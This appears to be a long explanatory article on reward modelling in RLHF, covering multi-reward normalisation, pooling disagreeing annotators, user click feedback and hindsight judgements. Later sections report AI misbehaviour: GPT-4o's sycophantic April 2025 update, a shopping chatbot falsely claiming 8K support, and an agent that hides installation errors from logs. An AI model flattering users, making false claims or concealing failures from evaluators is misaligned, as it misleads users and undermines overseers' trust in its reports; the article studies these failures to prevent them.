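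Both methods depend on a threshold, which comparisons alone can't supply because they don't determine where zero falls on the scale. In Safe RLHF, annotators compared answers and also labelled each one as safe or unsafe, so that a harm score of 0 would mark the boundary. A developer who wants to use a constraint should plan to collect some judgements of single answers.

### Mixing preferences, rubrics and automatic checks

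Developers now often train on several rewards at once, such as a preference score, an automatic check of whether the final answer is correct and a limit on length. They often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against others to the same prompt by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the 4-to-1 error from the earlier example if the true spread of quality is the same for medical answers and emails. But it also removes real differences in importance. Four answers with rewards of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get the same advantages as four with rewards of 2, 12, 22 and 32. Some recent versions of GRPO leave out the division, so the 4-to-1 error stays.

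The usual way to combine several rewards is to add them and then calculate the advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose a prompt has two answers, each scored by two pass-or-fail checks. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the other answer passes both. GDPO calculates an advantage for each reward first and then adds them, so an answer that passes both checks gets 1.41 instead of 0.71. It then rescales the totals across the whole training batch.

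Adding rewards before normalising them also lets the one with the highest variance dominate, even when the developer has given the others substantial weights. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into programs, gives this as a reason for normalising each reward separately.

In experiments with small language models, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools, its average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its output had the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

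Another test rewarded a model of the same size for solving maths problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (chunks of text). After training, its accuracy on the AIME competition problems was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO kept accuracy almost unchanged while cutting the share of answers over the limit from 91.5% to 6.5%.

All the rewards in these experiments were automatic checks of things like correctness, format, length and bugs. A learned preference reward is harder to handle, because it has an arbitrary scale and training can exploit its mistakes. The table shows an invented group of four answers to a maths problem.

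| Answer | Correct | Preference reward | Simple sum | Sum of separate advantages | Sum if preference counts only for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (1) | 2 | 3 | −0.06 | 3 |
| B | Yes (1) | 4 | 5 | 0.40 | 5 |
| C | No (0) | 6 | 6 | −0.87 | 0 |
| D | No (0) | 12 | 12 | 0.52 | 0 |

The simple sum puts both wrong answers first. Calculating the advantages separately moves C to the bottom, but D, which is wrong but very well written, still ranks first. Normalising has given correctness and style equal importance, which the developer may not have intended.

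Rubrics raise the same issue. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge, often another AI model, scores one at a time. *APE* (2026), which trains models to improve prompts for image generators, uses GDPO when a model that can read images scores several criteria. If one answer out of 16 meets a criterion, normalising gives that answer an advantage of 3.75 on it. If half of them meet it, each of those gets 0.97. The larger advantage is useful when few answers meet a criterion because it is difficult, such as giving a complete proof, but unhelpful when few meet it because it is trivial and nobody asked for it.

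Changing the weights can change which reward takes priority. Doubling the weight on correctness, for example, would put both correct answers first in the table. But Liu, Dong and colleagues found that weights didn't reliably have the intended effect when one reward was much easier to earn than another. With a larger maths model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers to AIME problems exceeded the limit. They exceeded it clearly more often only when the weight fell to 0.25. Keeping an answer short is easier than getting it right, so the model learned to keep answers short first at almost any weight.

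Making one reward conditional on another worked better. When short answers earned the length reward only if they were also correct, accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, as a developer who puts correctness first should expect. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects under the conditional reward.

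The last column of the table applies the same idea to the preference reward, and both correct answers now come first. This works only because the preference rewards happen to be positive. Subtracting 12 from all four would leave every predicted comparison unchanged, but A and B would then score −9 and −7 while the wrong answers stayed at 0, so training would favour the wrong answers. One remedy is to subtract the lowest preference reward in the group from all of them before applying the condition, so that a correct answer cannot lose points for its style.

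## Pooling annotators who answer the same question differently

Even when all the feedback has one format, two annotators who read a question the same way can value different things, use the scale differently, or answer with different amounts of noise.

Suppose Ana scores two replies 7 and 2, while Ben scores them 5 and 4. Ben may care less about the difference between the replies, he may avoid extreme scores, or he may have been guessing. Asking him to score them again would show whether he was guessing, but it wouldn't separate the other two explanations. Asking Ana and Ben only which reply is better would hide the difference in their scores, because both would pick the first.

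### Identical votes, opposite averages

Suppose 60% of annotators favour answer A, with β × gap = 2, and the other 40% favour answer B, with β × gap = 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second picks B 99.8% of the time, so A wins 53% of the comparisons in the pooled data.

A developer who wants the answer with the higher average reward has to split each product into β and a gap. Here are two ways to do it:

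| | β is 1 for everyone | The second group has β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First group's gap | 2 in favour of A | 2 in favour of A |
| Second group's gap | 6 in favour of B | 1 in favour of B |
| Average reward | B ahead by 1.2 | A ahead by 0.8 |
| A's share of the pooled choices | 53% | 53% |

In the first case, the second group cares three times as much as the first. In the second case, it cares half as much but answers very carefully. More data wouldn't distinguish the cases. Even if the developer knew everyone's group and asked each person a thousand times, the two groups would still pick A 88% and 0.2% of the time in both. Comparing how strongly different people prefer something therefore requires an assumption beyond the choice data.

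Standard training code builds in this assumption by setting β to 1, which treats the most consistent people as the ones who care most. This is sometimes plausible, since someone with a nut allergy will reliably reject a recipe with peanuts. But a meticulous annotator will reject a misplaced comma just as reliably while caring much less about it.

Averaging ratings also assumes that one step on the scale means the same to everybody. Whitfill and Slocum collected prices, which depend on wealth because $5 matters less to a rich annotator. They divided each person's prices by the spread of that person's prices, which assumes that everyone cares equally about a typical improvement.

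### What pooled comparisons recover

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when hidden context is present, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, an answer's average chance of winning against the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues use the same average to show how a compromise answer can beat the majority's favourite.

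The Borda count depends on where each person ranks an answer, not on how much they care. An answer that beats 90% of the alternatives in one student's ranking gets 0.9 from that student, whether it is mildly useful or determines whether they go to college. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US. Suppose the information is worth 20 to the poorest fifth of users and −1 to everyone else. Including it raises the average value to users by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons, so training removes it.

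Even with pooling, the fitted order matches the order by average reward if people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions, but disagreement about grants doesn't, because it is concentrated on a few answers and always involves the same people.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives annotators happen to see. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, two equally common types of user judge three answers:

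| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

B has the highest average. DPO ranks B above A when C makes up 2% of the answers that annotators see, but ranks A above B when C makes up 4%, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. The participants hadn't compared pairs, so these figures depend on the formula that turned their answers into rewards. Still, they suggest that developers who change how they sample candidate answers should check whether the ranking changes too.

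### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version of their method, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean A − mean B) / √(SD A² + SD B²))

Here Φ is a curve much like σ, based on the normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If only A's standard deviation changes, to 3, A wins just 63% of the time. A controversial answer can therefore have a high mean without a high win rate. A second version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced reward values.

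They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, mixed together without labels, so the hidden context was which question the annotator had answered. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They also measured how often the model agreed with annotators about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

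| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious scoring | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced values, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

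Cautious scoring judges an answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean. All of the improvement comes from this step, since without it both versions preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did.

The method did detect that something was missing. In the mean-and-spread version, the share of variation in reward that depended on the answer itself was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the mixture. This is good evidence that the method can detect when annotators have followed two contrasting instructions, but weaker evidence that it can detect different values among annotators who follow the same instructions, which the experiment didn't test. The developer in this case also knew which question each annotator had answered, and could have trained two reward models instead.

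Cautious scoring also favors some people over others, because it gives a low score to an answer that most people love and a few hate. This is appropriate when the answer explains how to make a weapon, but it would also lower the score of an answer that mentions the Pell Grant if richer users disliked reading about it enough.

### Finding hidden groups

If developers could identify the groups their annotators belong to, they could at least fit a reward for each, but anonymous pairwise comparisons may not reveal those groups. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on every pair among three answers. They might all be indifferent, or half might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. The comparisons look the same in both cases. But if each annotator ranks all three answers, indifferent annotators will produce all six possible orders, while the two groups will produce only two.

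Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that no algorithm can always recover even the order of the average rewards from anonymous comparisons. Their proof assumed error-free choices. Later researchers extended the result to the Bradley–Terry model, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous choice curve. In one of their arguments, they multiply everybody's rewards by 100, then replace 99% of the population with people who don't care. Each answer's average reward stays the same, but almost every vote is now a coin toss, whichever answer was ahead.

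Statisticians had already studied whether the groups can be recovered. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves a general result for a family of models that extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, which implies that two or more types are not identifiable from pairwise choices alone. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that two Bradley–Terry types can be recovered from pairwise choices among five or more items, except in special cases that have zero probability of arising by chance. Both results hold because a single exception is enough to prove the first, and the second allows exceptions.

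The number of items matters because with too few, there are more unknowns than win percentages. With two types of annotators and n items, the unknowns are 2(n − 1) reward gaps and the first type's share of the annotators. Four items give six win percentages for seven unknowns, while five give ten for nine. Chatbot developers usually have two answers per prompt, which gives one percentage for three unknowns, so to find groups they have to assume something about how people's tastes carry over from one prompt to another.

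Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study this problem in language-model training. They show that binary comparisons aren't enough to identify hidden types when each annotator gives only a limited number of them, whereas rankings of three or more answers are enough under their model. Ranking three answers takes longer than choosing between two, but requires only a modest change to the annotation form.

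Asking people twice also helps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices can't separate lasting disagreement from passing noise, or from people with no preference who had to pick something. Repeated questions identify the lasting part, and an option to abstain identifies the people with no preference. Their measure of lasting disagreement is proportional to

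(chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person asked twice disagrees with themselves)

In the 60–40 example, two randomly chosen annotators would disagree 50% of the time, but one annotator asked twice would give different answers only 13% of the time. If everyone were instead nearly indifferent, with a 53% chance of picking A, both figures would be 50%. Asking each annotator twice would therefore show that the annotators are divided, but not whether the average favours A or B, because the two cases in the table have the same reversal rates.

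Saravanan and colleagues tested the idea only on simulated data that followed their assumptions, including that people don't remember their first answer.

### What annotator labels make possible

Shirali and colleagues ask what methods like DPO can do when the developer records who gave each judgement. They aim to maximize the average reward across annotator types, and prefer this to alternatives such as helping the worst-off type because comparisons don't determine the zero point of each type's reward. Adding a constant to one type's reward could therefore change which type is worst off, but not which answer has the highest average.

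In that argument, the zero is unknown but the unit is known, because every type has the same choice curve. If the units are unknown too, the average is no safer than the alternatives. In the 60–40 example, changing the second group's unit reversed the result.

If people's rewards share a unit, a developer can estimate how much their reward gaps vary from knowing only that certain pairs of judgements came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues add a term for this variation to the DPO loss. In a small simulation with three types of user, the average reward was highest on either side of the middle of the answer range. Standard DPO favoured answers in the middle, while the corrected version favoured those on either side. The correction is approximate and works best when people don't differ too much.

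With a judgement from every type on every pair, an exact method is possible. It trains only on pairs where all the types agree. This sounds odd, but it works because the odds of a unanimous verdict depend on the sum of everybody's gaps. Take a panel with three people from the first group in the 60–40 example and two from the second. With β = 1, the odds of a unanimous vote for A over a unanimous vote for B are

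exp(3 × 2 − 2 × 6) = exp(−6), or about 1 to 400

Dividing the −6 by five people gives −1.2, the correct average gap. But only about one panel in 590 would be unanimous, so the developer would have to throw away nearly all the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this form that reliably finds the best model must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

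They also tried the method on a language model with 8 billion parameters, relabelling Anthropic's data with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous verdicts raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they redrew the three votes on each pair until all three agreed, and the experiment doesn't count the discarded votes. With human annotators, those votes could easily cost more than a gain of four points is worth.

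They also suggest a more practical approach, which is to fit a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards and use the result to relabel the comparisons. This uses all the data but requires enough judgements from each type. Averaging also still assumes that the rewards share a common unit.

### Remedies and what each one assumes

Several methods let people differ in one respect by assuming that they are alike in another.

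| Remedy | What can differ | What people are assumed to share |
|---|---|---|
| Per-rater scale correction | How high and how widely they score | One ranking of the answers |
| Annotator-specific β | How noisily they choose | One reward |
| Sign estimator | What they value | An average with equal disagreement on either side |
| Response times | What they value | How much evidence they need before choosing |
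| Clustering | What each group values | One reward within each group |
| Personalised reward model | What each person values | The link between earlier judgements and later ones |

**Scale correction.** Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with one reward model for everybody and converts its output into each person's scores:

score = slope × reward + offset + error

A generous rater has a high offset, and someone who uses the whole scale has a steep slope. Because a few ratings give only a rough estimate of either, PEBS moves each person's values part of the way towards the group average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

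variance between people / (variance between people + uncertainty of this person's estimate)

If an annotator seems to score 20 points above average and the two variances are equal, the weight is one half, so PEBS uses an offset of 10 points.

Giving each person their own slope and offset, rather than using the same ones for everyone, reduced the typical error in predicting held-out scores. For 1,394 people in PRISM, the error fell 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. On PluriHarms, it fell 9.7%. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers stayed at 68.3%, because rescaling a person's scores by a positive slope can't change which answer scores higher.

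On PRISM, correcting the offset alone reduced the error by 7.5%, while correcting the slope alone reduced it by 0.7%. The offset gain appears even when the reward model's outputs are shuffled at random, because it mainly reflects that some people give higher scores than others. A developer who only compares scores from the same person removes the offset without a separate correction. The correction is more useful when different people have rated different answers and the developer wants to train on the ratings directly.

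PEBS also needs enough data from each person. It did worse than the shared correction when people had given about three ratings, and better when they had given five or more. It improved predictions for 72% of people and made them worse for the other 28%. It can't represent the two groups in the 60–40 example, because they rank the answers differently. The slope also can't show whether someone feels strongly or just likes extreme numbers.

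**Annotator-specific β.** For comparisons, the equivalent correction gives each annotator j a separate rationality coefficient:

P(A preferred to B | j) = σ(βⱼ[r(A) − r(B)])

The developer has to fix one annotator's β, or the average, to set the unit. In the small study by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β for each person made no clear difference for comparisons.

This works if everybody wants the same thing and some people are careless. If people want different things, it can cause a minority's preferences to be ignored. Someone whose tastes differ from the group's, and who picks the group's favourite half the time, gets a β of 0 and therefore has no influence. In the 60–40 example, if A is the better answer by 2, the second group needs a β of −3, which would mean that its members can reliably tell which answer is worse and choose it. Before giving anyone a low β, a developer should check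 whether that person also gives inconsistent answers to repeated questions. If the answers are consistent, the person disagrees with the group rather than answering carelessly.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) changes the loss instead of the model. It shows that, under certain conditions, standard training gives each person a weight that depends on the average of p(1 − p) over many pairs, where p is the person's chance of picking a given answer in a pair, so decisive people count for less. For the pair in the 60–40 example, p(1 − p) is 0.105 in the first group and 0.0025 in the second.

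Their method ignores percentages and looks for the reward that ranks the preferred answer first in as many comparisons as possible. This recovers the order of the average rewards if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the answer with the higher average reward.

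The researchers simulated users with AI personas calibrated to real people, without forcing their disagreements to be symmetric. Changing the loss reduced the error in the estimated direction of the average preference from 63 degrees under standard training to 41. It also reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons. The improvement is substantial for a change to the loss, but it comes from simulated users.

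The 60–40 example is asymmetric because the larger group has a mild preference and the smaller group may have a strong one. The sign estimator picks A because A wins 53% of the time, and it would still pick A even if the average favoured B by 1.2. In general, the estimator can handle some people answering more noisily than others, but only if how noisy they are is unrelated to what they want.

**Response times.** People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence accumulates towards one of two thresholds, at a speed set by the reward gap, and the person chooses when it reaches one. Ignoring the times reduces the model to Bradley–Terry, with β equal to twice the threshold.

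In principle, this could separate the two cases in the 60–40 example, which produce the same choices. If the second group has β = 1 and a gap of 6, its average decision time in the model is 0.08 units. If it has β = 6 and a gap of 1, meaning its members are cautious and have a mild preference, the average is 3.0 units, about 36 times as long.

However, the method of Echenique and colleagues estimates a single threshold for everyone. It needs no annotator labels, and it recovers the average preference even if each person makes only one choice. But in the second case the groups have different thresholds, so the main assumption fails. On simulated data and an existing dataset of choices between payments at different times, the method did about as well as a version that knew the true threshold, while a method using only choices remained biased. These tests did not include chatbot answers, where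 response time may depend more on an answer's length and the annotator's reading speed than on how strongly the annotator feels.

Chidambaram and colleagues cluster annotators into types and train a language model for each type. They alternate between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and training the models using those probabilities. Shirali and colleagues note that this kind of procedure is not guaranteed to find the right types. Even when it does, a developer who wants a single model still has to decide how much weight to give each type.

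A personalised reward model adapts to the individual. It can take some of a person's earlier judgements as context and score new answers for that person without further training. This assumes that the person's tastes are stable and that the training data covered enough similar people for the model to generalise from those judgements. Raj cites a benchmark of individual preferences on which the best reward models chose correctly only 75.9% of the time. On PRISM, a method that matches people to learned prototypes predicted scores more accurately than PEBS did, but it needed extra computation for each answer.

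If every user can have a different answer, the developer can give A to the first group and B to the second without comparing how strongly people prefer each one. This is the best solution for things like length and tone. It doesn't help when one person's answer affects others, as with instructions for making a weapon, or when a company needs one policy for everybody.

### Voting instead of averaging

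Perhaps the developer shouldn't try to compare strengths. Elections don't measure how much each voter cares, and social choice theory offers many rules that combine rankings without this information. On this view, the Borda count is a respectable voting rule rather than a failed attempt at an average. It also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge can be an advantage.

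This is a reasonable reply, particularly if annotators are meant to represent the public and each should have an equal say. But such a rule does not protect a minority with much more at stake. In the Pell Grant example, it counts a small inconvenience to one student as equal to another's chance of affording college.

It also gives up some consistency. Arrow's impossibility theorem states that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of basic requirements at once. One requirement is that the order of A and B shouldn't depend on people's views of C. The Borda count violates this requirement, which is why the share of answer C could decide between A and B. Majority voting avoids that problem but can produce cycles with no overall winner. Echenique and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes strengths of preference aren't compared between people,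 so allowing such comparisons is one way to avoid the impossibility.

Annotators can also manipulate the vote. Under the Borda count, someone who wants A to win may do better by ranking its closest rival last than by answering honestly. A paid crowdworker has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot's answers might have one.

Developers who pool annotators' judgments by vote still have to decide what the options are and who votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to designing a ballot, which includes the annotators' instructions and the set of answers they see. Because the result depends on these choices, it makes sense to settle them before anyone sees the votes.

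Voting doesn't remove the effect of noise either, if each annotator votes with a single hurried choice. Suppose the first group in the 60–40 example becomes more careless, so that its β × gap falls from 2 to 1. The group now picks A 73% of the time, and A's share of the pooled choices falls from 53% to 44%. B wins, although 60% of annotators still prefer A. For the vote to reflect what annotators prefer, the developer would have to ask each person several times and count their most frequent answer.

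## Combining feedback given in different circumstances

Asking one person several times makes a verdict more reliable only if the circumstances stay the same. Someone may press thumbs-up on a chatbot's travel plan as soon as it appears, then thumbs-down a week later after missing a connection. These clicks should not be averaged as two noisy readings of one opinion, because the person knew more the second time. Circumstances also affect what an action means. If a user sends another message within ten minutes, a companion chatbot has probably held the user's interest, but a technical support chatbot may have failed to fix the problem.

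### Paid judgements and everyday clicks

Paid annotators judge the items a developer assigns to them, whereas users choose whether to click. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 700 are satisfied with it. If 1% of the satisfied readers press thumbs-up and 5% of the others press thumbs-down, the developer receives 7 approvals and 15 complaints, an approval rate of 32% even though 70% of readers were satisfied. The developer could measure this bias by asking a random sample of readers whether they were satisfied.

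Clicks can also be wrong. *CleanRM* (2026), which deals with approve-or-disapprove feedback, notes that the error rate varies between items and generally can't be worked out from the noisy feedback alone. Suppose 60% of the clicks on a batch of answers are approving. It could be that every click is accurate and 60% of the answers are good, or that 70% are good and a quarter of the clicks are wrong, since 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 is also 0.6. The method therefore requires a small set of clean judgements, which solves the statistical problem, but somebody still has to decide whose judgements count as clean. If the clean judgements come from paid annotators, the developer has assumed that the annotators are right whenever users disagree with them.

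*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and gives an unusually detailed account of how Meta used feedback from both annotators and users. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The researchers also trained models to predict five user actions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, pressing thumbs-up, pressing thumbs-down and writing feedback. User data remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The researchers used only the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up, and only to select good answers as training examples. They call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

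Using a doubtful signal to pick the best of a few answers that a model already gives seems sensible, because this leaves less room to exploit its errors than reinforcement learning does.

The setting mattered even within paid annotation. Some of Meta's annotators read an existing conversation and compared two possible replies, while others chatted with the character and compared replies as they went. The latest reward model in the paper predicted 74.6% of the choices about existing conversations but only 65.0% of those in live ones. Live choices may be noisier, or people in a conversation may care about something a reader can't see, such as whether the character picked up on a joke. Both explanations fit the accuracy figures.

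Results also differed between settings in Meta's clearest failure, version 12. Reward models scored it above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user conversations, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal conversations. When Meta tried version 12 on real users, the number who engaged with the characters barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates, or any win rate above 65%, as a warning of overfitting. The 65% threshold comes from a handful of releases, so other developers shouldn't copy it, but comparing the two settings takes very little effort.

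### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had more serious trouble with an update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

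In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more careful about causes.

OpenAI's account includes some facts that the company was in a position to know. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Tests on prepared prompts generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gave the new model to one random group of users and the old model to another, users of the new model seemed to like it. No test required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users, and later called that decision wrong.

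The explanation is more tentative, and OpenAI calls it an early assessment. It says that each change may have contributed, and believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The explanation is plausible, since adding any signal to a weighted reward reduces the relative influence of the rest. But neither account reports repeating the training without the thumbs signal, and the incident doesn't prove that thumbs data caused the sycophancy.

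OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, this bias raises both the training reward and the test result, so a good result gives little reassurance that the model isn't flattering users.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results look good. The most relevant promise for training was in the first account, where OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

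### Judging before and after the consequences

People's long-term satisfaction can differ sharply from what they report at the time. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. During training, a larger language model played the shopper, decided what to buy, and judged which of two conversations had been better. It made this judgment immediately in one version of the training, and in the other only after receiving a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the shopper's requirement.

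The researchers scored the shopper's decision separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scored 0.8.

After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, a small chatbot had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shoppers' decisions scored −0.71. When it was trained with simulated hindsight instead, the rating was 0.41 and the decisions scored 0.18. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot trained on immediate feedback said two of the products had it when none did.

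The researchers then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Feedback used in training | First rating | Second rating | Decision score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

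In the top row, the same people changed their rating of the same conversations by more than a point. The two chatbots would have seemed equally good from the first ratings alone.

Hindsight was unusually easy to use in the experiment because participants had one assigned requirement, and buyers gave their second rating after learning whether the product met it. Outside the experiment, outcomes also depend on luck. A restaurant recommendation can be sound even if the chef has a bad night, so a developer shouldn't treat every disappointment as a sign of bad advice.

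Liang and colleagues argue that even unreliable simulated outcomes can be used for training. The simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so exaggerating doesn't help the chatbot. When they used the small chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator, decisions still scored 0.12. Their argument is good as long as the simulator isn't given the chatbot's claims. If it is, a false claim about 8K resolution could affect the simulated outcome too.

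They also derive how long an evaluator needs to wait. Suppose each step into the future counts for a fraction γ of the one before. After N steps of hindsight, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the possible error is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. A day may be long enough to judge a restaurant recommendation but is far too short to judge career advice.

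### Judging work that is partly out of sight

Evaluators can also be wrong about what has already happened. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show the user a short summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this with a deliberately simple example. An agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, which lets other programs use the card for calculations. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

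The possible outcomes have these values:

- The agent installs the drivers and stops: 1
- It also installs CUDA: 11
- The CUDA installation fails and the log shows the error: −4
- The CUDA installation fails and the agent has hidden the error: −5

Stopping early and hiding a failure produce identical logs. Stopping early is worth 1 and hiding a failure is worth −5, so an evaluator who thinks the two are equally likely will value that log at the average, −2. A hidden failure therefore looks better than a visible one, which is worth −4.

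Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success. Trying it with errors visible is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. Hiding errors is really worth 3, but it appears to the evaluator to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Ordinary training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. In this case, training would favour leaving errors visible only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log concealed a failure.

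Making evaluators suspicious can cause a different problem. In the last two columns of the table, the installation is assumed to succeed only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

| What the agent does after the drivers | True value, 50% success | Apparent value | True value, 10% success | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
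| Tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When an installation is unlikely to succeed, the agent should stop. But stopping looks suspicious, so training favours visibly attempting an installation that is almost certain to fail. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", and they use "deceptive inflation" for concealment that training rewards. They prove that the agent must show at least one of these faults if the log depends only on what happened and none of the strategies that training favours is truly optimal.

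If the developer knows what evaluators believe when they see each log, the observation model can use the value evaluators expect in place of the true value. In simulations of this task and a similar one, this correction led to the best action in three of four cases. It failed in the 50% case above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks both are equally likely. Values of 11 for each would then produce the same feedback as 1 for a success without that arrangement and 21 for a success with it, and the second pair of values would favour hiding errors.

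More judgements of the same logs can't resolve this, but judgements based on full records for some items could. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing these expensive judgements with cheap ones based on partial views, but the developer shouldn't simply pool the two kinds. With β = 1, evaluators with full records prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 27% of the time, while those with only the log prefer it 88% of the time. In an equal mixture, the hidden failure is still preferred in 57% of comparisons.

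### AI judges and users' complaints

Human and AI judges differ partly because they know different things. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied complaints that users write during a conversation, which are more informative than clicks. They had a model insert four kinds of error into strong answers to 500 difficult requests. One error removes the condition from a database command, so it deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each faulty answer with and without a simulated complaint. The researchers also repeated the exercise with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

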